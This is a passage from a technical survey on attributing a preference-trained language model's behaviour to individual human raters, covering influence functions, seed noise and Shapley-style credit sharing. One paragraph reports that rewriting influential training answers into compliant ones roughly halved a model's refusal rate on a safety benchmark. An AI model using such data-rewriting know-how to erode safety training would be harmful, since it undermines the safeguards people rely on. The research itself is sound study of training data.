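Min and colleagues also ran the length test on the original data, with no planted flips, and found the 47 mislabeled pairs out of 100 mentioned earlier. Four reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged pairs without seeing the existing labels. They disagreed with only 13 of 100 random labels. In the sycophancy test, they disagreed with 55 labels among the method's top suspects and 33 among the random ones. The method does find bad labels in real data, but the reviewers often agreed with the original rater even on its top suspects.

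In the sycophancy experiment, reversing the 6.26% of labels with the most harmful scores raised the reward model's accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on validation pairs where the better answer was less sycophantic. On pairs where the better answer was more sycophantic, accuracy fell from 74% to 68%. The length experiment showed a similar trade-off, but it is hard to interpret because the reward model trained on the original labels got only 49% of the combined validation pairs right, which is no better than guessing.

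These results don't rank raters, because the researchers scattered the length flips at random through the data instead of assigning them to one simulated person. They found a kind of biased label, but a developer would still need to know who made each one. For length, the developer could count how often each rater chose the longer answer, without computing gradients. Sycophancy is harder to count, and the influence scores were less accurate at detecting it.

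Min and colleagues came closest to studying a rater when they simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. People had already scored the answers in HelpSteer2 for correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Alice and Bob each chose between answers using a weighted sum of those four scores. Alice counted length slightly against an answer, while all five versions of Bob counted it in the answer's favor. Bob labeled 8,218 training pairs and initially agreed with Alice on about 73% of them. Alice labeled only 432 validation pairs.

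The researchers calculated how each of Bob's labels affected the loss on Alice's pairs. They treated the more harmful half as mistakes and used a standard classification method to find new weights for Bob that separated the two halves. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%, even though Bob supplied every label in the experiment.

Bob also had an advantage over real raters, because he and Alice worked from the same scores for every answer and differed only in how they weighted them. A real non-expert might not notice that an answer is incorrect, and changing the weights would not fix that. The paper proposes experiments with real people and with several raters as future work.

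### The same labels can help one model more than another

Because labels that contradict a model pull hardest on it, the same label can affect two models very differently.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this with DPO in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. They left out the Hessian to save computation, so a pair's score was the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of 3,000 validation pairs. In their convention, a high score means that training on the pair should lower the validation loss. The calculation still took about 10 hours on one high-end processor for the Llama model.

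Zhang and colleagues then split the pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately. As expected, the lowest-scoring pairs made the models worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The highest-scoring pairs helped at first, but then the loss on separate test pairs began to rise, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. They attribute this to the subjectivity of preferences, which makes any validation set an imperfect guide. Leaving out the Hessian may also have contributed, because without it the formula doesn't account for what the rest of the data already teaches. A company that paid for high scores like these would be rewarding labels that lead to overfitting.

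For larger experiments, the researchers replaced the gradient calculation with one that needs less computation and selects approximately the same pairs. It compares a pair's loss before and after a model trains on the validation data, and checks how strongly the model prefers the chosen answer. Training on the 52 to 64% of pairs it selected gave better results than training on all of them. The selections varied by model, but overlapped more between models of the same family than between families.

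Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. The partial overlap between selections doesn't fully support this, because a pair could drop out of a selection by becoming less useful, not harmful. The labels in UltraFeedback came from an AI system, so the study can't show how a human rater's effect would vary between models. But if the result carries over to human raters, a company that trains two models on the same labels could estimate that a rater's work greatly benefited one model and barely benefited the other.

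### No estimates yet for real raters in preference data

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that calculates influence for each real rater in a preference dataset. The crowdworker study involved real people but did not use preference pairs, and the preference pairs in Min and colleagues' study were not linked to identified people.

MultiPref would allow such a study because it includes rater IDs. *BA-DPO* (2026) used 30,847 of its judgements, from 227 raters, after removing ties. Each rater contributed 136 judgements on average, or 0.44% of the total. The paper estimates how strongly each rater favours features such as longer answers, so that training can correct for it, but it does not estimate how much any one rater changed the model.

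One of the models in *BA-DPO* has only half a billion parameters. A lab could retrain a model of that size 227 times, leaving out one rater each time, and compare the results with summed influences, as Koh and colleagues did. Four people judged each pair, so most pairs would stay in the data when one rater's labels were removed, and the comparison would mainly show the effect of that rater's choices. The other judgements on the same pairs would also make that effect smaller, and the lab would have to distinguish it from random differences between training runs.

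## How far can estimates of a rater's effect be trusted?

The obvious way to check an estimate of a rater's effect is to retrain the model without that rater's labels, but the result also depends on the training seed. With a different seed, the measured effect may change in size or even sign, so the estimate has to be compared with a spread of values from different runs rather than a single true value.

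### Retraining as a yardstick

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the problem early and clearly in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, then retrained without each image in turn. Using ten seeds and the last five saved versions of each run, they obtained 50 models with the image and 50 without it. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether removing the training image reliably changed the loss on the test image.

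The standard deviation across runs was frequently larger than the average size of the effect. When the starting parameters varied between runs, the average p-value (the probability of a difference this large if the image had no effect) was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When the starting parameters were fixed and only the order of the data was shuffled, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. A well-calibrated test of images with no effect would average about 0.5, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. These figures are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for judging any one of them.

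The architecture mattered too. When only the data order varied, adding a third layer raised the average for the digits from 0.025 to 0.370. A vision transformer, which is built more like a language model, reached 0.786 with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated influence functions for these models, and the average estimates didn't correlate with the average results of retraining. Scores from one related method varied much less than those from retraining, which they interpret as overconfidence. They did find some pairs of images with a consistent effect across runs, and they recommend trusting attribution only in such cases.

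A rater's effect is easier to estimate than a single image's. If 500 labels push the model in the same direction, their combined effect can be hundreds of times that of one label, while the variation between random seeds stays about the same. Whether the effect is large enough to detect still depends on the rater's share of the data. The careless rater among 200 changed the win rate by 0.125 points, but two runs might differ by 1.4 points because of their seeds alone.

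### Predicting the spread of outcomes

If retraining gives a spread of results, a method could try to predict the whole spread. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues do this in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). They train the model several times, estimate what each run would have produced without the data in question, and compare the two sets of results.

To estimate the missing results, they follow each run step by step. Let $\Delta\theta_t$ be the estimated difference that removing rater $r$ has made to the parameters after $t$ training steps. It starts at zero and changes according to

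$$\Delta\theta_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,\Delta\theta_t+\frac{\eta}{|\mathcal B_t|}\sum_{i\in r\cap\mathcal B_t}\nabla_\theta\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

Here $\mathcal B_t$ is the batch of labels used at step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that batch. The last term removes the direct contribution of the rater's labels to the update at step $t$. The first term carries forward differences from earlier steps and shrinks them in directions where the other labels pull the parameters back.

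Unlike the usual derivation of influence functions, this calculation doesn't assume that the loss has a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this estimate approaches the influence function after long training, even when there are several minima. That may be why influence functions sometimes work on neural networks.

A developer can compare the two sets of results by their averages, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far the results in one set would have to move to match the other. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a different point shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Removing a rater who supplied the only labels on some subject might also increase variation between runs. The model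 could handle that subject well in one run and badly in the next, while its average score barely changed.

### Influence as a guessing game

Another approach is to ask how easily somebody could tell that the data were missing. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, imagine leaving out a group of examples with probability one half, training the model, and then trying to guess from a measurement of it whether the group was there. The group could be all the labels from one rater. If the guesser wrongly reports missing labels with probability $\alpha$ and fails to notice missing ones with probability $\beta$, the influence score is

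$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. When the measurement follows a bell curve of the same width with and without the labels, $\mu$ is the distance between the two centers in standard deviations.

For the careless rater, a 0.125-point effect and a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 1 point give $\mu=0.125$. A guesser who looks at one model and accepts 5% false alarms would notice the effect 6.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing at random. To notice it 80% of the time, the guesser would need a $\mu$ of about 2.5. (This is close kin to the privacy limit on auditors, except that a privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset and $\mu$ describes the one the developer has.)

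A single score isn't always enough to rank data. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains once would do better to delete the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would do better to delete the second. They prove that such ambiguities disappear when training consists of very many similar steps, because the outcomes then approach a bell curve.

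Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so f-INE estimates it from one. At regular points during training, it computes how closely the gradient on a test question matches the gradient of a batch with the rater's labels, and that of a batch without them. It uses the two resulting sets of numbers in place of the outcomes of many separate runs. It then tries different cut-offs between the sets and keeps the score with the largest magnitude.

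This shortcut could distort the result because variation within one run may not match variation between runs, and because picking the largest score over many cut-offs tends to make data with no influence look influential.

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B by adding 50 negatively slanted examples about each of two subjects, Joe Biden and abortion, to a set of instructions. For Biden, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the planted examples in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, an existing method based on average gradient similarity. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three runs than those from LESS. These results are encouraging, but consistency alone isn't evidence of accuracy, as Nguyen and colleagues' overconfident method showed.

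### Asking about one particular model

The third approach removes the randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, start by splitting the expected error of any prediction $\hat f$ of a measurement $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first part, but the second comes from the seeds, and no method that looks only at the data can reduce it. So the researchers fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and change only the weight of each example in the loss. Giving an example zero weight removes its effect on training while the others keep their places in the order. The variance is then zero, and the question is about one particular model.

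MAGIC computes the exact rate at which the measurement changes as each example's weight changes. It works backward through training, reloading or recomputing the model's state as it goes. This takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One pass covers every training example but only one measurement, so scoring a model on 1,000 separate prompts would take 1,000 passes. A developer who judges all raters by the average loss on one set of trusted pairs would need only one pass.

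The rate is exact, but using it to predict the effect of cutting an example's weight to zero is a straight-line approximation, which gets worse as more data are removed. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in the examples' weights roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth without some adjustment. When training isn't smooth, removing one rater may change the model a great deal simply because any small disturbance would.

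MAGIC therefore estimates a rater's effect on one particular model, while distributional attribution and f-INE are better suited to estimating the rater's effect on models in general. These effects can differ. If removing a rater's labels raises the win rate by 1 point with half of all seeds and lowers it by 1 point with the other half, the rater changed every one of those models but had no average effect on the win rate. The effect on the particular model is relevant when someone complains about the model that the company released, and the average effect is relevant when the company is deciding whether to hire the rater again.

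Even the second answer applies only to one set of labels, because the methods vary only the seeds. To draw a conclusion about a *kind* of rater, a developer would also need to vary the labels, for instance by collecting new ones from the same person. A developer with a near-perfect method for estimating a rater's effect on a single model could average its results over many seeds to answer the general question about those labels. But an average alone doesn't show the effect in any single run.

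### Scoring the predictions

Researchers commonly compare attribution methods using the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model, and record its loss on a test example. They repeat this for many subsets and use the attribution method to predict each loss. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over test examples. Because the score depends only on order, a method whose estimates of every effect were ten times too small could still score 1.

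Ilyas and Engstrom report that, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they trained to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the effects well. The comparison slightly disadvantages the older methods, which are designed to predict an average over seeds but were tested here on a single run. The removed subsets were also all random, whereas a rater's labels may reflect a common habit.

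When the seeds aren't fixed, the score itself contains statistical error. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that noise in the retrained models pulls the score toward zero. For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the relationship is

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $R$ is the number of runs averaged for each subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Their subsets each left out half of the data, and their median values of $\lambda$ were 3.43, 0.19 and 0.39 in the three settings below. From these we can work out the highest score that a perfect method could expect.

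| Setting | Half the data removed, 1 run | Half removed, 5 runs | 0.5% removed, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

The last column applies the formula to a group the size of one rater in 200. It assumes that the effects of individual examples add up and that seed noise stays the same. Under those assumptions, removing a random 0.5% instead of half makes $\lambda$ about 50 times larger, and a method with no errors would score only 0.17 on the image classifier. Real raters could be easier to detect if their labels all push in one direction, but a low score on small groups doesn't prove that a method is bad.

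Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models on each subset, measuring how much they differ, and subtracting that noise. This let them reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also corrected a bias from using too few subsets, so that on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets gave the accuracy that had previously required 96. These corrections evaluate the method more fairly, but they don't reduce the noise in its estimate for any individual rater.

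### What tests on language models found in 2026

The step-by-step formula given earlier describes plain gradient descent, where each step follows the current gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also carries momentum over from earlier steps and rescales the step for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch affects the estimates. For models trained with AdamW, they removed one example from one training step and reran the rest of training to measure the true effect. They compared the true effects with estimates from the plain formula and from a version that accounts for AdamW.

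| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation, plain formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error comes from approximating each training step as linear. These errors accumulate until the end of training, so they are larger when the learning rate is high and for examples the model saw early. Two raters could therefore do identical work, but the estimate for one could be less reliable because the model saw that rater's labels first. Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that indicates the size of each example's error without retraining. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89, so a developer could at least use it to identify which estimates to distrust.

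Even if the estimates are good enough to produce a list of influential examples, those examples may not be relevant to what the model learned. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again after removing every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical feature or fact. Where only the model trained on the full data had learned it, they checked whether three attribution methods ranked the removed sentences highly.

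On average the methods did, but the lists for individual questions were mixed. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples had the relevant construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure for the largest model was 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. For a question about Paris being the capital of France, for example, the top ten might include sentences that mentioned Paris but not France.

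Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. A model can learn something about "hurt himself" from "hurt his knee", and Sindlinger and colleagues found many such partial matches. But a developer who traces bad medical advice to a rater would need to look at the rater's labels, since a high score doesn't mean they were about medicine. The researchers used only one seed, and they warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

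The choice of method can also determine who gets the blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, or word overlap. Their full rankings of the training data agreed moderately when the methods used the same kind of information, but very little when they used different kinds.

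Schoenegger and Roth found more agreement when they asked whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. But their test fits a separate weight for each question, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked everything in reverse order would pass. For a rater whose pay depends on the ranking, that would be the worst possible disagreement. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim.

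A more practical test is to change the influential data and see whether the model's behavior changes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions to find the training examples that should most encourage a model to decline unanswerable questions, and those that should most discourage it. Each group made up 2.5% of the training data. They then deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers, keeping the data in the same order each time.

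Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the answers worked much better. The models declined more often when the new answers were refusals and less often when they weren't, and the changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave a similar result. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard safety test. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal gave 0.825, and so did deleting those that supposedly discouraged it. Deleting random examples gave 0.806. But rewriting the supposedly encouraging examples so that the answers complied with the requests lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631.

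Reversing the label on a preference pair is the counterpart of rewriting an answer. If the result for written answers also holds for preference labels, a rater could look unimportant when a developer deletes their labels and still have been able to do considerable harm by reversing them. It would be unfair to hold that ability against a rater who labeled the pairs correctly.

### What a fair finding about a named rater would need

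A developer who wants to tell a rater that their labels made the model worse in general needs more than an estimate from one run. If the rater's effect on the win rate averages −0.3 points across ten runs with different seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.7 to +0.1. The developer can't rule out that the rater had no effect or even helped.

That interval accounts only for random variation between seeds. A formula that underestimates the effect of similar labels will do so in all ten runs, so the interval may be narrow and still miss the true effect. To find such errors, the developer would have to retrain without a few groups of labels, each about as large and as consistent as one rater's work, and compare the results with the predictions.

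Testing many raters also increases the number of false alarms. If none of 200 raters did any harm, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about ten of them. Looking only at the worst score doesn't help, because the lowest estimate among 200 equally good raters will on average be about 2.7 standard errors below the middle, which looks like strong evidence on its own. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of raters, which gives each one a false-alarm rate of 0.025%. The developer should also choose the attribution method and the trusted test pairs before seeing any rater's score, because trying several and reporting one also amounts to running extra tests.

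For the careless rater among 200, this correction raises the number of direct retraining runs needed from about 1,000 with the careless labels and 1,000 without to about 2,600 of each. A good attribution method could need far fewer runs, because it compares the model with and without the rater inside each run. If an average member of WebGPT's top five were equally careless, the win rate would change by about 2.5 points. The formula then gives about six runs of each kind, even after a correction for testing all 56 contractors. In practice the developer would want a few more, because six runs give only a rough idea of how much the random seed affects the win rate.

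## How should credit be divided among raters who agree?

Even if a developer could remove all randomness from training and measure leave-one-out effects exactly, the results could mislead when raters agree. If five people flag an answer as dangerous and three flags are enough for the developer to act, removing any one person still leaves four flags, and the developer still acts. Each person's measured effect is therefore zero, although together the five decided the label.

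Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination, meaning that more causes are present than the outcome needs. Developers often create it on purpose by paying several people to label the same pair so that no single mistake decides the result, but this also hides each person's good work.

### Five votes where three would do

Let $N$ be the set of five raters and $v(S)$ the value that a group $S$ produces by itself. The value $v(S)$ is 1 if the group has at least three members and 0 otherwise. A rater's marginal contribution to a group is the increase in $v$ when the rater joins, which is 1 if the group had exactly two members and 0 otherwise. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to turn marginal contributions into a score.

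The leave-one-out effect measures only what a rater adds to the other four. Those four already have enough votes, so the effect is $1-1=0$. This is the right number for a developer who wants to know what would change if this one vote were lost.

The Shapley value imagines the raters joining one at a time, in random order, and averages a rater's marginal contribution over all orders. The third person to join raises the value from 0 to 1, and each rater is equally likely to be third, so each gets 1/5. The general formula for $n$ contributors is

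$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value divides the whole result into shares. The other four raters can form six groups of two, each with a weight of $2!\,2!/5!=1/30$, and these weights add up to $6/30$, which is again 1/5.

The Banzhaf value gives every group of the other raters the same weight. There are 16 such groups, counting the empty one, and the rater is decisive for the six groups of two, so the value is 6/16, or 3/8. The value is the chance that this rater would be decisive if each of the others decided by coin toss whether to take part.

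*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If five raters agree, two of the others would have to switch sides, making the vote 3–2, before any one rater's vote was decisive. So $k$ is 2, and each rater's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

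The scores react differently when the number of votes needed changes:

| Votes needed, out of five cast | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/5 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1 |

The Shapley value is always 1/5, because the raters are interchangeable and their shares have to add up to 1. A developer therefore can't use it to tell whether a rater is dispensable. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, similarly proves that a model in a collection of AI models can get a positive Shapley value even if a mixture of the others reproduces its behavior exactly. The Banzhaf values and degrees of responsibility do vary, but in the three-vote case they add up to 15/8 and 5/3 respectively, so they can't serve as shares without rescaling.

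The leave-one-out effect is zero partly because we calculated it after seeing a unanimous vote. Suppose that each rater errs independently 25% of the time and the majority decides, with ties broken by a coin toss. Before anyone votes, four raters have an 84.4% chance of choosing the correct label and five have an 89.6% chance. Adding the fifth rater therefore raises expected accuracy by about 5 points, even though that vote turns out to be unnecessary on most pairs.

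### Shapley values for training data

For training data, $v(S)$ becomes the performance of a model trained only on the labels from group $S$. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, list four conditions, or axioms, that together allow only the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole improvement, $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- **Symmetry.** Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
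- **Nullity.** A contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** If the performance measure is a weighted sum of two others, so is each contributor's share.

These can reward copying, even though they sound fair. In an example from Han and colleagues, a contributor adds 3 when working alone, 2 on average when one other person has already contributed, and 1 when two have. The contributor's Shapley value is the average, 2. If the contributor submits the same data from a second account, the two accounts together receive 7/3. With more copies, the total approaches 3, the amount the contributor adds when working alone. Han and colleagues prove that copying never lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment when returns diminish, meaning that a contributor adds less to a larger group.

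One reply is to use a payment rule that doesn't reward copies. Under the Banzhaf value, a contributor who earns 2 without copies still earns a total of 2 with one copy, but only 1.5 with two. Under leave-one-out, the total drops to 0 with the first copy, because the original and the copy each make the other unnecessary.

The theorem doesn't cover the five-vote example, where returns don't diminish because the first two votes add nothing and the third adds all the value. But if the software counts one person's second account as a sixth voter, each account gets a Shapley value of 1/6, and that person gets a total of 1/3 instead of 1/5.

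A rule that discourages people from duplicating their own data doesn't protect them when someone else copies it. If somebody else submits a copy of the first contributor's data, that contributor's payment falls from 2 to 7/6 under Shapley, to 1 under Banzhaf, and to 0 under leave-one-out. Zheng and colleagues prove that duplicating an entire dataset splits its Shapley value equally between the originals and the copies, so a middleman could take half of the creators' money without adding any information.

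They propose an asymmetric Shapley value, which averages only over orders in which the originals come before the copies. In the example, the original contributor gets the full 2 and the copier gets nothing. Someone who improves the data gets the value of the improvement.

Giving original labels priority over copies works if the developer knows who copied whom, but it would treat raters who agree independently poorly. If the five raters count in order of arrival, the third gets all the credit. If the first three count as originals and the last two as extras, the first three get 1/3 each and the last two get nothing for the same work. An independent second opinion is useful evidence and a copied one isn't, but the two labels can look identical in the dataset.

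### Different measures, different shares

The axioms don't specify how to measure performance. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued the same training data by accuracy and by F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases. For Shapley values, the correlation between the two rankings (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) was 0.95 on one dataset and −0.47 on another, where examples that ranked high by one measure tended to rank low by the other. Banzhaf rankings were usually more stable (0.87 on the second dataset), but on a third dataset their correlation was 0.40, against 0.67 for Shapley.

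Researchers respond by checking how much the ranking of raters depends on the weights given to helpfulness and harmlessness. Because of linearity, a developer can compute each rater's value for the two goals separately, then try any mixture without retraining. If one rater has values of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another has 1 and 2, the first ranks higher whenever helpfulness has more than a third of the weight. To defend the ranking, the developer therefore has to justify putting the weight above or below a third.

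Less obvious choices also change payouts. Shapley values depend on how well a model would do if trained on only a handful of examples, though no developer would build such a model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, varied the minimum size a group must reach to count as having a trained model, up to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, the payout for a typical example varied by about five times the average payout, although the model trained on the full dataset never changed. Switching from squared error to its square root also changes the payouts, even though both rank models identically.

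A dishonest developer could search through such options for the one that favors a chosen group, and Diehl and Wilson show that the search often takes little more computation than calculating the values. Leave-one-out avoids the small-group problem because it uses only the full dataset and the dataset with one contributor missing. But like Shapley values, it depends on the test data. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that Shapley values change with the validation set and that injected noise pulls them toward zero.

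### What it costs for a language model

Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a separate model for every possible group of raters, which takes $2^n-1$ training runs for $n$ raters. That is 31 runs for five raters and more than a million for 20.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce this to one run per contributor. They train the base model on each source of preference data separately and record how much each source changes the log-probability of an answer. To estimate the score that a group of sources would give an answer, they add up the changes:

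$$\text{score}_S=\log\pi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_0},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base model gives the answer and $\pi_i$ is the probability after training on source $i$ alone. For nine sources of prompts in UltraFeedback, they needed nine runs instead of 511. Across four families of base models, the reconstructed scores differed from those of actually trained models by at most twice as much as repeated training runs differed from each other. The sources' values were broadly consistent under three reward models, though two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood out under one of them.

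The sum reproduces sequential training, in which the model learns from one source at a time and each stage starts from the result of the last. If two raters give identical labels to identical pairs, ordinary DPO on the pooled data has the same ideal solution as DPO on one rater's labels, because duplicating every pair leaves the average loss unchanged. In sequential training, by contrast, the second rater's labels shift the model again by the same amount, so the raters' agreement strengthens the trained preference. The experiment also estimated the value of large sources, whereas a single rater with a hundred or so labels may not supply enough data to train a useful model alone.

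Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid the extra runs altogether. They divide the credit for each small training step among the examples in that step, then add up each example's credit over the whole run. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $a$ the gradient of the validation loss, $H_{\text{val}}$ the matrix of second derivatives of that loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, the credit for one step is approximately

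$$\eta\,a^{\top}g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H_{\text{val}}\sum_{j\in\mathcal B}g_j,$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the batch. The first term rewards an example for pushing the model in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The second reduces the reward when other examples in the batch push the same way.

A toy model with a single parameter shows why the second term matters. The parameter is at 0 and should be at 1, and the loss is half the squared distance, or 0.5. Two identical labels each move the parameter by 0.5, so together they eliminate the loss. The first term alone credits each label with 0.5, for a total of 1, which is twice the drop in loss. With the second term, each gets 0.25, its exact Shapley value. Leave-one-out gives each only 0.125. The faster version of the method uses only the first term, which treats contributions as additive. Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out then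 all give the same number, which hides the overlap between labels that agree.

Real training steps are much smaller than this. When Wang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on general text, the error in predicting a step's effect was generally below 10% with the first term alone and below 4% with both. The one-term version took about as long as normal training, and the two-term version took about twice as long. Around 16% of the training texts had negative scores, and a model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't show that they would be a fair basis for pay.

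When two agreeing raters' labels fall in different batches, this method credits them in the order they were used rather than averaging over both orders. In preference training, the earlier label would usually have the larger gradient and get more credit, because the model already leans toward the raters' shared preference by the time it reaches the later one. The developer also has to choose the validation data before training, and the fast calculations are exact only for plain gradient descent, which the researchers use to approximate Adam and similar optimizers.

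*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) puts one record into a model's prompt, without any training, and measures how much more likely the model becomes to predict the human's choice on a similar record. This takes little enough compute to use on individual preference pairs, but a record that helps as an example in a prompt may not have the same effect in training.

Large pools allow a different shortcut. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that, as the number of contributors $I$ grows, the Shapley value of contributor $i$ gets close to

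$$\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{I}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{I-1}\Big).$$

Here $n_i$ is the size of the contributor's dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how far the contributor's data differ from the pool in ways that affect performance. For a rater whose labels resemble everyone else's, $c_i$ is close to zero, and only a remainder on the order of $1/I$ is left. With 200 equal raters, the factor multiplying $c_i$ is 0.029, compared with 0.005 for leave-one-out. A distinctive rater therefore looks almost six times as important under Shapley, which also averages over small groups where one person's labels stand out. (The theorem assumes that performance depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on the amount, so it leaves out the benefit of simply having more labels.)

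### Payment can rest on an agreement

A payment rule also affects who chooses to work. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors, who each decide whether the pay is worth the cost of taking part. When returns diminish and each person's cost is below the budget, paying in proportion to leave-one-out effects guarantees that a stable outcome exists, meaning one in which nobody gains by changing their own decision. With Shapley payments, there is sometimes no such outcome.

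If each cost is also a small fraction of the budget, every stable outcome under the leave-one-out rule gives the platform at least about half the value it could have bought if it had known everyone's costs. Shapley payments guarantee nearly the same share on average when contributors keep adjusting their choices by trial and error.

The leave-one-out rule penalizes raters who agree. If one vote is enough, a second rater earns nothing and quits, leaving a single rater who collects the whole budget. This is efficient if the second opinion is worthless. A developer who wants five opinions as protection against mistakes has to include that protection in the definition of $v$, as in the calculation of accuracy before the vote. If three votes are needed and exactly three people take part, each is decisive, so each is due the entire budget under the rule. The guarantees don't apply in this case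 because returns don't diminish.

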